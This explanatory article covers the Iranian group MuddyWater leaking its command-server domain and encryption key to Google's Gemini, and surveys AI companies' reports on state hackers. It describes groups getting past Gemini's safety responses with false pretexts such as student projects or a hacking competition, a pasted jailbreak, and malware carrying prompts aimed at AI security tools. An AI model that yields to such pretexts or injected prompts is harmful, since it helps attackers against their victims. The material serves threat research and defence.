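# How the Iranian hacking group MuddyWater exposed its own command server to Google's Gemini

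## MuddyWater, command servers and what AI companies can see

In November 2025 Google reported that MuddyWater, a hacking group that works for the Iranian state, had asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's command server, the computer from which it sends orders to machines it has broken into, and the key used to encrypt the traffic between them. Google used what it learned to disrupt the group's campaign. The only first-hand account is *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the team that tracks hackers for the company.

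### An arm of Iran's intelligence ministry

By then, MuddyWater had a public record of about eight years. The security firm Palo Alto Networks dates its activity to at least 2017. On 12 January 2022, the American military's Cyber Command described the group in *Iranian intel cyber suite of malware uses open source tools* as "a subordinate element" of Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, which watches the regime's opponents at home and abroad. Cyber Command published samples of the group's malware with the statement, but did not explain how it had traced the group to the ministry. Iran rejected the charge as "psychological warfare", according to USIP's *Pentagon Links Hackers to Iranian Intelligence*.

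Six weeks later American and British agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, repeated the attribution in a joint advisory, *Iranian Government-Sponsored Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against Global Government and Commercial Networks*. The agencies said the group began working for the ministry in about 2018.

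Security firms choose their own names for the groups they track, so MuddyWater appears under many names. Google calls it TEMP.Zagros, and Palo Alto Networks calls it Boggy Serpens. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) uses GreenGolf and lists Mango Sandstorm as another name. Seedworm is also common.

The group mostly spies. The 2022 advisory lists telecommunications, defence, local government and oil and gas among its targets, across Asia, Africa, Europe and North America, and Palo Alto Networks adds the Caucasus and South America. According to CISA and its partners, MuddyWater can pass stolen data and access to victims' networks to the Iranian government and to other hackers. It also occasionally carries out destructive attacks. In February 2023 it disrupted the Technion, an Israeli technical university, while posing as a criminal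 ransomware gang called DarkBit.

MuddyWater usually breaks in with a phishing email, a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful file or link. It often sends these from real accounts it has hijacked at another organisation, so the recipient sees a familiar sender and a spam filter that scores senders by reputation doesn't flag the address. The attachment may be an Excel sheet with a macro, a small program inside the document that runs once the reader clicks to enable it.

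The group long relied on other people's software once a victim had clicked. Palo Alto Networks describes the group's early campaigns as fast, noisy and unsophisticated. The hackers installed Atera, ScreenConnect or SimpleHelp, commercial products that IT departments use to control staff computers remotely, and collected passwords with free tools such as LaZagne. This saves development work, and a remote-administration product attracts less suspicion than unknown malware.

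MuddyWater never relied entirely on public tools, though. By early 2022 the British and American agencies were already describing several malware families the group used, including PowGoop, Small Sieve and Mori. When Google wrote in 2025 that MuddyWater had shifted from public tools to custom malware, it probably meant that the group was using a larger share of custom malware, rather than trying it for the first time.

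### How a command server works

A command server lets a spy keep controlling malware after it has infected a victim's machine. The infected machine checks in with the server, receives an order, carries it out and sends back the result. The machine usually starts the connection because firewalls restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones, which can look like ordinary web browsing.

CISA and its partners published the full code of one of MuddyWater's backdoors (programs that give an attacker continuing access), a script only a few lines long. Once running on a victim's computer, the script sends an identifier for that victim to a fixed internet address. If the server there replies with text, the script decodes it and runs it as a command. It then encodes the output and sends it to the same address in a cookie, a small piece of data websites use to recognise returning visitors. After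 20 seconds it starts again.

The orders may come from a person at a keyboard. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks ran a later MuddyWater program on a test machine. About 12 hours after the program first checked in, at five in the afternoon Tehran time, someone looked at the network settings, then the list of user folders, then the desktop of a user whose name had appeared in that list. The operator also sent a command that this version of the malware had no function for, either by mistake or because other versions exist.

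Hackers encrypt this traffic because the victim's network may have monitoring equipment that would otherwise recognise the commands or stolen files. The encryption in the printed backdoor is extremely weak. It combines every byte with the number 2 using an operation called exclusive-or, which here flips a single bit, so the letter A becomes C. Applying the same operation again turns C back into A. The same key therefore encrypts and decrypts the message, and anyone who has it can read whatever traffic they have recorded. Serious ciphers are far harder to break without the key, but if both ends share one secret key, anyone who obtains it can also decrypt the traffic.

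The server's address needs protecting because defenders who know it can block it, ask the hosting company to shut the server down, and search their logs for every machine that has contacted it, which gives them a list of likely victims. To prevent this, according to the 2022 advisory, MuddyWater has run malware from behind a network of proxies (relay computers that conceal the real destination) and passed messages through hacked websites that victims' machines contacted at random. Small Sieve communicated through the messaging service Telegram, so its traffic looked like ordinary Telegram traffic. In some operations, one server sent out scripts while another received the stolen data.

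Despite this care, the infected machine still needs the server's address and a key to decode the replies, so both must be somewhere it can reach. The easiest place to put them is in the program's code, where programmers call them hard-coded values. The backdoor in the advisory has both hard-coded, and U.S. Cyber Command noted that a PowGoop script often contained the server's address too. MuddyWater was therefore leaving secrets in its scripts years before anyone reported that it had shared such a script with a chatbot.

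### What reaches the company behind a chatbot

Gemini runs on Google's computers, so whatever a user types or pastes is sent to Google. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own machine sends the developer nothing. Hackers who choose a hosted model like Gemini usually get a stronger model and have no hardware to maintain, but the company can see what they submit and may have a team looking for them.

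Under the mid-2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects prompts, uploaded files and Gemini's answers, along with details of the device and browser and a rough location based partly on the IP address. Human reviewers read some of the chats. By default, Google deletes a user's saved activity after 18 months, but it keeps chats that reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. If a user turns saving off, Google still keeps each chat for 72 hours and may use it, with human help, to protect itself and the public. It may also keep some data longer for security and to prevent abuse. The 72-hour and three-year periods were already in the terms Google published in March 2025, months before it reported the MuddyWater case.

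These terms cover the consumer app and website. Work and school accounts may have different terms, and Google did not say in its November report which version of Gemini MuddyWater had used. The terms also establish only what Google is allowed to look at. With so many users, presumably no person reads most chats, and some process has to select the few that people do read.

A safety response is a refusal or limited answer that Gemini gives when a request appears dangerous. It can be triggered by a classifier, an automatic filter that flags requests or answers likely to break the rules. Training can also teach the model itself to decline, without a separate filter. An account ban blocks the customer rather than a single request, and usually follows an investigation. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Sandra Joyce (2025) describes these as separate remedies: Google disables the accounts and projects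 of the hackers it identifies, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses what the investigators learned to strengthen the classifiers and the model.

Safety responses and account bans both have gaps. After a safety response, the user can rephrase the request or add a pretext, a false story about who is asking and why. After a ban, the same people can try to open another account. But a refusal can still expose the hackers, because their script is already on Google's computers when Gemini declines to help with it.

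### What the companies had reported by early 2025

AI companies had been publishing what they saw state hackers doing for almost two years when the MuddyWater case came out. Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began on 14 February 2024 by describing five groups: two Chinese, one Russian, one North Korean and one Iranian. The Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, has links to the Revolutionary Guard, a military force separate from MuddyWater's ministry. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the group had used language models to write phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It had also sought code for communicating with remote servers and advice on disabling antivirus software.

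The investigation had started outside the chatbot, with Microsoft, which was tracking more than 300 hacking groups by their servers and online identities. Microsoft passed what it knew to OpenAI, which could then look for the same traces among its own users. OpenAI closed the accounts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI judged that its models gave such groups only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from ordinary public tools. Both this method and the later reports are much less likely to pick up a group whose servers nobody is tracking.

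In October 2024, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) described two more Iranian cases. One involved CyberAv3ngers, another group with reported ties to the Revolutionary Guard, which attacks the small industrial computers that run pumps and machinery. Its past targets include a water authority in Pennsylvania. Its members asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of such devices and which industrial routers were commonly used in Jordan. From these questions, OpenAI could identify products that the group might be planning to attack and that earlier public reporting had not covered.

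The other case, Storm-0817, is the closest precedent for MuddyWater's mistake. This Iran-based group asked ChatGPT to help debug Android spyware it was still writing. The code showed that the program could copy contacts, call logs, screenshots, browsing history and the phone's location. The group also asked for help with the software for its command server. OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) recounts that the company learned from this how the server was set up and which domain name the hackers were using for their tests. OpenAI also saw a likely target, an Iranian journalist critical of the government. The group seemed to be testing a data-collection tool on the journalist's Instagram account. OpenAI disabled the group's accounts and passed the technical details to other companies.

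So a state group, Storm-0817, had shown OpenAI its unfinished malware and its server's domain a year before Google's report, and OpenAI had said so publicly. The cases differ in that Storm-0817's malware was not yet fully operational, and OpenAI did not mention an encryption key or the disruption of a running campaign. OpenAI also explained that such finds were likely to recur because hackers mostly used its models after they had email accounts and internet access but before they released their malware. Email providers can see hackers earlier and victims' antivirus software can detect them later, but an AI company can see the malware while they are still writing it.

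Google published its first broad account of Gemini's misuse, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, in January 2025. GTIG matched Gemini accounts to hacking groups it already knew and examined their prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model. It found state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries, and the Iranians were the heaviest users. More than ten Iranian groups had used Gemini. One of them, APT42, which specialises in phishing, accounted for over 30 percent of the Iranian hackers' use. Iran also accounted for three quarters of Gemini use by influence operations, the networks that spread propaganda through fake accounts. That figure is often quoted with the hacking figures, but it measures a separate activity. All these figures measure how much known groups used one company's chatbot, not how skilled they were.

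Most of the Iranian hackers' requests were ones any programmer or researcher might make. They asked Gemini to explain error messages, debug scripts, and translate texts into Farsi, Hebrew and English. They also used it to look up published software flaws, foreign defence organisations and anti-drone systems. Across all countries, attempts to get round Gemini's safeguards were crude. One group pasted in a publicly available "jailbreak", a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules, and asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group gave up on the session.

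Google concluded that AI was making hackers more productive without giving them new capabilities. It compared the chatbots to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made attack kits that save skilled people time and help beginners learn. Google has an interest in finding that its product does little harm, as do Microsoft and OpenAI, which had reached similar conclusions. Still, the requests the three companies describe fit that conclusion reasonably well. The conclusion applied to the models of the time, and by May 2026 Google was reporting that it believed AI had helped develop an attacker's exploit for a previously unknown software flaw.

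Google named only APT42 in its account of the Iranian hackers. If MuddyWater was among the other groups, the public did not learn of it until November.

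## How MuddyWater gave Gemini its server address and encryption key

Google described MuddyWater's mistake in its report of 5 November 2025, under the heading "Student Error". Google wrote that MuddyWater was using Gemini for research to help it write its own malware, including web shells and a command server in Python. A web shell is a small script that an attacker hides on a web server. The attacker sends commands to the script in web requests, and the server runs them.

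Google called MuddyWater's move away from public tools "an evolution in the group's capability". The security company Group-IB also found that MuddyWater had sharply reduced its opportunistic campaigns that used remote-administration software. ESET, another security company, described a campaign that used a new backdoor, MuddyViper, as more focused and refined than the group's earlier ones.

MuddyWater had used Python command servers before, though. Deep Instinct's *PhonyC2* (2023) traced one such program, PhonyC2, back to at least 2021 and judged it the successor to an older one, MuddyC3. PhonyC2 let an operator list the infected computers, open a command line on one, or send the same command to all at once.

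### The student and the script

Gemini gave safety responses to some of MuddyWater's requests. To get round them, the group posed as a university student working on a final project, or claimed to be writing a paper or an "international article" on cybersecurity. These pretexts were plausible because students on security courses do write programs that take commands over a network, and the code looks much the same whoever asks for it.

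Google compared the ploy to that of a Chinese group that claimed to be playing in a hacking competition. Google wrote that this false story got the Chinese group useful help from Gemini, but it did not say that MuddyWater's stories worked.

MuddyWater gave Gemini a script and asked for help with it. The script waited for encrypted requests, decrypted them, and followed their instructions to transfer files and run commands remotely. It contained its encryption key and the domain of the group's command server (the readable name that computers look up to find the server's numerical address).

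Google did not say whether the script was meant for the server or a victim's machine. Infected machines usually contact the server, so a program that waits for requests could run on the server. But it could just as well run on a victim's machine, as a web shell does when it waits for requests and runs commands sent remotely. The key may be more useful if the script was for the server, because a server may use one key for many victims, while a program on a victim's machine may have its own.

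Google mentioned one domain and one key. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* uses the plurals "domains" and "keys", which Google's text doesn't support. Google wrote that the exposed information included these two items, so the script may have revealed more, but that isn't evidence of a whole network of servers.

MuddyWater had been careless before. Deep Instinct could study PhonyC2 because the group had left the source code on a server whose list of files anyone could open. The same server held a record of commands the operators had typed, including two addresses that Microsoft had already connected to the attack on the Technion. *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can't See Clearly* (k3yp0d, 2026) describes another lapse in March 2026. An outsider has to find an open server to learn anything from it, but MuddyWater sent its script directly to Google, which employs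 people to look for such groups.

### What a domain and a key are worth

Google did not describe how it used the domain and the key. This section therefore reasons generally about what investigators can do with a domain and a key, using an invented example. Suppose a spying group's script contains the domain updates.example and the key BLUE-KETTLE-42.

An investigator would probably start with the domain. Some companies keep a history, known as passive DNS, of the numerical addresses that each domain has pointed to. In this history, updates.example points to a rented server in the Netherlands, but a month ago it pointed to one in France, which also hosted mail.example. The investigator now has two servers and two domains to look into. The companies that rented out the servers may have payment details, and the registration records may show that both domains were bought using the same email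 address. An organisation that searches its own logs for updates.example may find a laptop that has contacted it every few minutes since March. The laptop is probably infected, and the first contact gives a rough date for the break-in.

Deep Instinct did something similar with MuddyWater's real servers. It began with a machine that it suspected the group still controlled and used passive DNS to find a domain that had also pointed to two other servers running the group's malware. The domain had a name made up of "6nc", a date and a few letters. The researchers looked for names with the same pattern and found four more domains that pointed to active machines, which they suspected were also MuddyWater's.

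Domain registration details can be just as revealing. DomainTools' *Part 2* (2025) examined 114 domains that the FBI and CISA had published in connection with LummaC2, a program that steals passwords and other data. Many of the supposed owners had Eastern European names and email addresses from the same provider. MITRE ATT&CK (2018), a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods that its editors still update, notes that MuddyWater reuses domains and favours a particular registrar and a particular hosting company.

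These links can mislead, because servers can share a feature without sharing an owner. Several PhonyC2 servers attached the same identifying label to their files, but Deep Instinct suspected that the hosting company had copied one ready-made server for many customers.

The key, BLUE-KETTLE-42, may let a victim that has recorded its traffic with the server learn what the spies took. However, many organisations log which addresses their machines contact but do not keep the contents. Both ends must also reuse a fixed key. If they agree on a new one for each session, the key in the script may not decrypt old recordings. MuddyWater's script decrypted the requests it received, presumably with the key in its text, so Google could probably have read any requests to that copy that it had on record. Whether other copies used the same key is unknown.

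A key can also help investigators find new malware. A group can buy a new domain in minutes, but changing a shared key means updating the server and every infected machine, so it may keep the old one. An investigator who searches a large collection of malware for BLUE-KETTLE-42 might find three files that contact three unfamiliar domains. Google is well placed to do this because it owns VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files. Recorded Future (2025) used keys in roughly this way to sort activity into clusters for CastleRAT, an unrelated piece of malware. But unrelated programs may share a key because their makers copied the same sample code, and strangers may rent space on the same server. A file that matches on both the key and the domain is therefore much better evidence than one that matches on only one of them.

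### Refusing a request and seeing it

The exposure came from what MuddyWater typed in, so it happened whether or not Gemini answered.

In a later report (February 2026), Google described UNC795, a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to fix its code, do research and develop tools for break-ins. The group set off safety systems, and Gemini did not build the forbidden tools it asked for, but Google could still follow what the group was working on.

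Google has not said how it picked MuddyWater's script out from other users' chats. Joyce wrote that Google's knowledge of government-backed groups and their campaigns helps it recognise such activity, which suggests that investigators may have known the account before they saw the script. The safety responses may also have drawn attention to it, or the domain may have matched one that Google was already tracking. When iTnews asked how the company monitors the use of Gemini, a spokesperson listed measures such as filters for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and the removal of suspicious links. Those measures mostly protect Gemini's users and do not explain how Google detects attackers who use it.

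Seeing a request after Gemini has helped with it is also much less useful than refusing it. UNC6418, a group that Google has not tied to any country, used Gemini to look for login details and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google disabled the group's assets, but only after the phishing emails had gone out. iTnews makes the same complaint more generally, saying that Google disables accounts after detecting misuse and that hackers can benefit from the model until then. This slightly understates the value of Gemini's safety responses, which work immediately, but it is true of every request they miss.

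It isn't known whether Gemini repaired the script, or whether the group used the repaired version before Google stepped in, so it's unclear how far this applies to MuddyWater. Either way, the incident gives a provider no reason to let its model help suspected spies in the hope of learning more. If the model refuses, the provider still has everything the hackers have already typed. A refusal could drive the hackers away before they reveal more, but when Gemini refused MuddyWater, the group kept trying, with stories about university projects.

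Banning the accounts has a drawback too, because it alerts the hackers. They can then buy a new domain, change the key and review everything else they pasted. They may also move to AI that the company cannot monitor. CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian group whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI closed in 2024, now runs AI tools inside its own infrastructure, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026), which cites research by Recorded Future. That report came two years after the ban, and the sequence alone does not show that the ban caused the move. An AI company may also still be able to see some of the group's activity, because IntelFusions calls the new arrangement an "in-house AI gateway", and a gateway can pass requests on to a hosted model.

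Investigators can reduce the drawbacks of a ban by mapping the servers and warning the victims before they close the accounts. But while they wait, the hackers keep access to both their victims and the chatbot. Google did not say whether it acted against the accounts or the campaign first. MuddyWater would have learned of its mistake eventually, since Google published a description of it.

### What Google did and what it left out

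Google said it disabled the "assets" associated with the activity, took broader action to disrupt MuddyWater's campaign, and strengthened its classifiers and the model.

The first two are vague. "Assets" could mean Gemini accounts, cloud projects or both, and Google did not explain what it did to the campaign. Google was more specific in its account of a spying operation that had reached 42 countries with a backdoor called GRIDTIDE, listing actions that included shutting down every Google Cloud project the attacker controlled.

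Google wrote that it had disrupted MuddyWater's campaign on the basis of the group's "operational security failures", meaning lapses in keeping its tools and servers hidden. The phrase alone is not very informative, since Google used almost the same sentence in February 2026 about several Chinese and Iranian groups without describing any lapses. In MuddyWater's case, though, the script shows one of the failures.

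Google gave no date for the incident, although it dated other cases in the same report to June and August 2025. It did not identify the victims or say how many there were. It also did not explain how it knew that the user belonged to MuddyWater, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

Google did not disclose whether Gemini fixed the script, or whether the hackers used the pretexts before or after sharing it. Google described the pretexts and the script separately and did not say that a hacker posed as a student while pasting in the code, though the heading "Student Error" may suggest this.

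It is also unclear how long the disruption lasted. MuddyWater was still active in late 2025 and early 2026, when, according to MITRE ATT&CK, it used Starlink satellite internet to communicate with its malware. The campaign that Google disrupted may have ended for good or resumed within days from a new domain.

Google may have had good reasons for some of these omissions, such as protecting victims or its own methods, but leaving out the domain makes the account especially hard to check. Deep Instinct published the server addresses when it wrote about PhonyC2, so other researchers could look for them in their own records. Without the domain from the script, nobody outside Google can tell whether MuddyWater's server went offline or whether other researchers already knew about it.

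## What else Google's November 2025 report found

The report described seven cases in which hackers linked to China, North Korea or Iran had used Gemini, including MuddyWater's. It also covered influence operations, the criminal market for AI tools and five malware families.

### Chinese groups

The group that posed as a contestant in a hacking competition first asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. Gemini answered that a detailed reply would not be safe. When the group claimed to be competing, Gemini gave it information it could use against the real system. According to Joyce, the group used the same story for several weeks while it worked on phishing, break-ins and web shells.

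Google disabled the group's assets but noted that the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. A filter based only on the wording of questions will therefore miss some spies or block some real contestants.

A second group, which Google suspects is Chinese, asked Gemini for help with most stages of a break-in, from researching targets to getting the stolen data out. It asked about Windows and about systems it did not know well, including vSphere, which runs many virtual computers on shared hardware, and Kubernetes, which manages programs spread over many machines. The group also asked how to use temporary access tokens it had for servers rented from Amazon, and had Gemini write commands to list what was running on a Kubernetes system. Google disabled the group's assets but did not say whether Gemini's advice had worked.

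APT41, a Chinese state group, spent August 2025 asking Gemini for help with code in C++ and Go. One project was command-server software that the group calls OSSTUN. APT41 also asked about two public libraries for obfuscation, or rewriting code so that analysts and antivirus programs struggle to recognise it. This was similar to MuddyWater's work, but Google did not mention an exposed server or key. Google wrote that relying on AI for development had led to serious security lapses "in some observed instances", but it described only MuddyWater's.

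### North Korean and Iranian groups

UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, asked Gemini to explain cryptocurrency concepts and where wallet programs store their data. It also had Gemini write Spanish-language work excuses and requests to reschedule meetings, which would help its members approach victims whose language they may not speak. Later it tried to get code for stealing cryptocurrency and fake software-update instructions to trick people into giving up their passwords. Google disabled the account but did not say whether Gemini had produced the code or the instructions.

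Google also saw UNC1069 impersonate people in the cryptocurrency industry with deepfakes (fabricated images and video). The group told its targets to install what looked like a component of the video-call program Zoom but delivered a backdoor called BIGMACHO. Google did not say that Gemini had made the deepfakes.

Another North Korean group, UNC4899, is known for supply-chain attacks, in which hackers reach their victims through a supplier's software. It used Gemini to write code, research exploits and improve its tools. Google inferred from its questions that the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. The report does not mention a finished exploit, and Google closed these accounts too.

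The Iranian group APT42 mostly wanted Gemini to write text for phishing emails. It often impersonated people at well-known think tanks and wrote about security technology or geopolitics, or invited recipients to events. It also used Gemini to translate specialised vocabulary and to research Israeli defence.

APT42's more unusual project was a "Data Processing Agent", a tool for searching personal data by asking questions in everyday language. For example, a spy with one table of phone subscribers and another of border crossings could ask where the owner of a certain number went in March, and the agent would turn the question into SQL, a language for querying databases. Google wrote that the tool was meant to find a phone's owner, track a person's travel and list people who had something in common.

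A programmer could already run such searches, so the tool would mainly have helped staff who don't know SQL. Google said that APT42 had tried to build and test it, but didn't say whether it worked. To get help, the group gave Gemini the layouts of several kinds of data, so Google could presumably see what sort of personal information APT42 held or expected to get, even if the group never pasted in any records.

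### Influence operations and the criminal market

Influence operations used Gemini to do research, translate, write articles and build automation tools. Google did not find the articles in circulation, found no evidence that the automation had succeeded, and saw no "breakthrough capabilities". Google could have missed articles that someone had rewritten before publishing. It still saw no breakthrough in May 2026, and Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* relays the same finding from a later report.

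Google also read advertisements for AI tools on English- and Russian-language criminal forums. Sellers of almost every notable tool said it could help with phishing. They copied the pricing of ordinary software, with advertisements in the free version and subscriptions for extras such as image generation. Google concluded that the market had matured in 2025 and was making attacks easier for people with little skill. Advertisements are weak evidence that attacks were becoming easier, because they show only what sellers promise.

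### Malware that queries a model

An antivirus program can recognise ordinary malware by its signature, a distinctive piece of its code. Some of the malware in the report leaves out part of its code and instead contains a plain-language request, which it sends over the internet to a language model while running. It then runs the code that comes back. That code can be different each time, so a signature has less fixed text to match.

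In June 2025 Google identified APT28, a Russian state group, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, whose computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. The malware looks like a program for generating images, but in the background it sends requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available language model on the hosting service Hugging Face. One request is for a Windows command that records details of the computer and its network, and another is for a command that copies the user's documents into one folder. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the hackers' server. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

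A programmer could have done most of the model's work here beforehand, since the requests are fixed and the commands are short. Using a model keeps the commands out of the file, but the hackers then depend on it to write them correctly every time. iTnews pointed out that Google did not confirm that this worked reliably. PROMPTSTEAL also probably used stolen access tokens, which stop working if Hugging Face cancels them.

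PROMPTFLUX opens a decoy installer and uses Gemini to get new code that disguises it from antivirus software. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour, with each new version keeping the instructions for the next rewrite. But in the samples Google described, the author had switched off the self-update function, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or network. Google did not link it to a known group, though the file names suggested ordinary criminals.

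According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that contacted Gemini. The malware's author was uploading new versions, probably to see whether antivirus programs caught them. Like MuddyWater, the author had left Google a useful lead in the code, in this case a hard-coded key for the Gemini account that PROMPTFLUX used.

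Google listed five families:

| Family | What it does | How it involves AI | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control of a computer | Contains prompts meant to get past AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Steals documents and system information | Gets commands from Qwen2.5-Coder | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals programmers' access tokens for the code-sharing services GitHub and NPM | Uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |
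| PROMPTFLUX | Installs itself behind a decoy | Uses Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Copies and encrypts files | Gets scripts from a language model | Experimental |

PROMPTLOCK was a research prototype from New York University. Md Raz and colleagues built it for a paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from reconnaissance to the ransom note. They found that it could, even with modest models that anyone can download. But the prototype could not spread to other machines or persist on an infected one, and it had no advanced ways of avoiding detection. ESET found it on VirusTotal in August 2025 and announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. The researchers then contacted ESET to explain that it was theirs, SecurityWeek reported, and NYU's engineering school confirmed this in NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware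 That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. Google called PROMPTLOCK a proof of concept but did not mention the university.

### The "new operational phase"

In its summary, Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which hackers were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations and no longer using AI just to be more productive. Yet further down, it compared the cases of UNC1069, APT42, the suspected Chinese group and the influence operations to its January findings, when hackers had used Gemini for productivity and not for new capabilities. It didn't make this comparison for the other four Gemini cases.

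Both statements can be true, because the first is mostly about malware and the second is about conversations with Gemini. Still, the malware Google had seen in operations is weak evidence for a "new operational phase". Google did not say that FRUITSHELL queries a model, and QUIETVAULT uses AI only to look for extra secrets. That leaves PROMPTSTEAL as the one clear case of hackers using a model to produce the main commands of an attack. Joyce was more careful on the same day, writing that hackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. In February 2026, Google again described the results of hackers' AI use as "productivity gains".

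It is also hard to separate making hackers more productive from giving them new capabilities. An expert in Kubernetes would have learned little from the commands Gemini provided, but the suspected Chinese group lacked that expertise. If the commands worked, the group could attack victims it might otherwise have left alone.

Several security researchers thought the malware was getting too much attention. Tony Gee of 3B Data Security called the discoveries "pretty minor" in *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025). He cited the malware researcher Marcus Hutchins, who had pointed out that PROMPTFLUX has no method of its own for evading antivirus software. It prompts Gemini for one, and Gee said Gemini "doesn't know how to evade AV".

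Google had not claimed that PROMPTFLUX worked, so this objection applies mainly to the headlines. It is also slightly overstated, because a model can rewrite a program so that an old signature no longer matches, even without information about the antivirus product. But the new version still has to do the same things on the victim's computer, and security software can monitor for those actions.

David Sancho of Trend Micro made the more practical argument that malware relying on an outside service has one more thing that can fail. Google, for example, had already disabled the keys. The connection can also expose the malware, since a request to Gemini stands out on a network where nobody else uses Gemini. Sancho said that all the samples called Gemini, but PROMPTSTEAL used a model on Hugging Face, where Google cannot cancel a key.

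Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4 expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have little or no effect on defenders. More than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal detected PROMPTLOCK, and more than half detected QUIETVAULT. Those figures are less comforting than Kraemer made them sound, because many scanners may have missed both.

Google's own researchers did not sound especially alarmed. Billy Leonard, a technical lead at GTIG, told Axios that this was not "the sky is falling", and was more worried about hackers downloading open models and weakening the models' safeguards. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of the malware was experimental but would soon be practical. The two sides mostly agreed about what the malware could do in November 2025 but disagreed about how much that mattered.

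### AI-enabled malware in 2026

The largest count since then supports the sceptics, though it has some important gaps. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Only 12 of them, or about 3 percent, had turned up on computers running the company's security software. Most of the rest were demonstrations, samples that organisations had used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached. Palo Alto Networks said its products had blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer.

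The 12 belonged to five families, none of them on Google's list. Eight of the files Unit 42 listed were FunkSec, ransomware whose makers probably used a language model to write part of it. Another posed as a recipe app and reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 didn't say that any of the five families queried a model while running. It concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That may be true of these families, but PROMPTSTEAL does query a model while running.

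The study's records from customers' computers also end in June 2025, the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, so the data is older than the study's date suggests. The records cover only Palo Alto Networks' customers, and the company has an interest in reporting that its products work. The 3 percent figure is a share of samples and may differ from the share of attacks, since one file can reach many victims while hundreds of demonstrations reach none. The study is good evidence that the amount of AI malware on VirusTotal is a poor measure of real attacks, but it can't show how common such attacks were in August 2026.

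Hutchins had not changed his mind much by the spring. *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026) drew on an April interview with Hutchins and Aaron Walton, both of the security firm Expel. It concluded that AI-generated malware was real but detectable, and that using it well still took expertise.

Newer malware does give the model more to do. In May 2026, Google described PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, describes CLOSEDQUORUM, malware that can ask up to four models what to do next and follow the majority, so it needs no orders from a person or a dedicated command server. Talos had no confirmation that anyone had used it in an attack, and the public copy contained placeholders instead of the keys needed to access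 the models.

By November 2026, Google was reporting more than prototypes. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant had found an attack system that exploited software flaws without human input. The flaws already had patches, so the system threatened organisations that had not yet installed them.

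## MuddyWater and state hackers' use of AI since the report

MuddyWater kept attacking after Google disrupted its campaign. Palo Alto Networks recorded phishing by the group from April 2025 to February 2026, before and after Google published its report.

The best-documented target is an energy and marine services company in the Middle East, which MuddyWater attacked in four waves. On 16 August 2025 it sent the company's engineers a fake progress report about subsea pipelines. On 30 January 2026 it sent the finance and supply staff a spreadsheet of payments in the local currency, and sent someone connected with the company an Air Arabia booking. The booking gave the passenger's name, route and fare type, so the group had probably already stolen emails or travel plans. But the booking was a Word file, and airlines normally send PDFs. On 11 February the group used a fake consumption report to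 deliver Nuso, a backdoor new to the researchers.

Many of the group's documents look blurred when opened. A message says an old version of Word or Excel is the cause and that the reader should enable the content. Doing so runs a macro that installs the malware while clearing the blur, so nothing seems wrong.

Group-IB first saw the attacks on 26 January and called them Operation Olalampo, which is also the display name of a Telegram bot the hackers used. Some of the documents imitated an energy and marine services company, probably the same one.

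MuddyWater registered the first domain for this operation on 21 December 2025, about six weeks after Google's report. The group seems to replace its domains often, so the timing doesn't show that Google forced it to move. The December domain served the malware for about four days, and two others lasted less than two weeks each. At that pace, blocking a leaked domain soon stops helping. Group-IB could still link the December domain to MuddyWater, partly because its server had shown the same web page as a server from October 2025.

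### Emojis in the backdoor

One of the programs in Operation Olalampo was CHAR, a backdoor written in the programming language Rust. It receives commands through the Telegram bot and sends back short status messages. Group-IB found four status messages containing emojis and concluded that an AI model had probably written parts of the code, and that the hackers had forgotten to clean up the messages.

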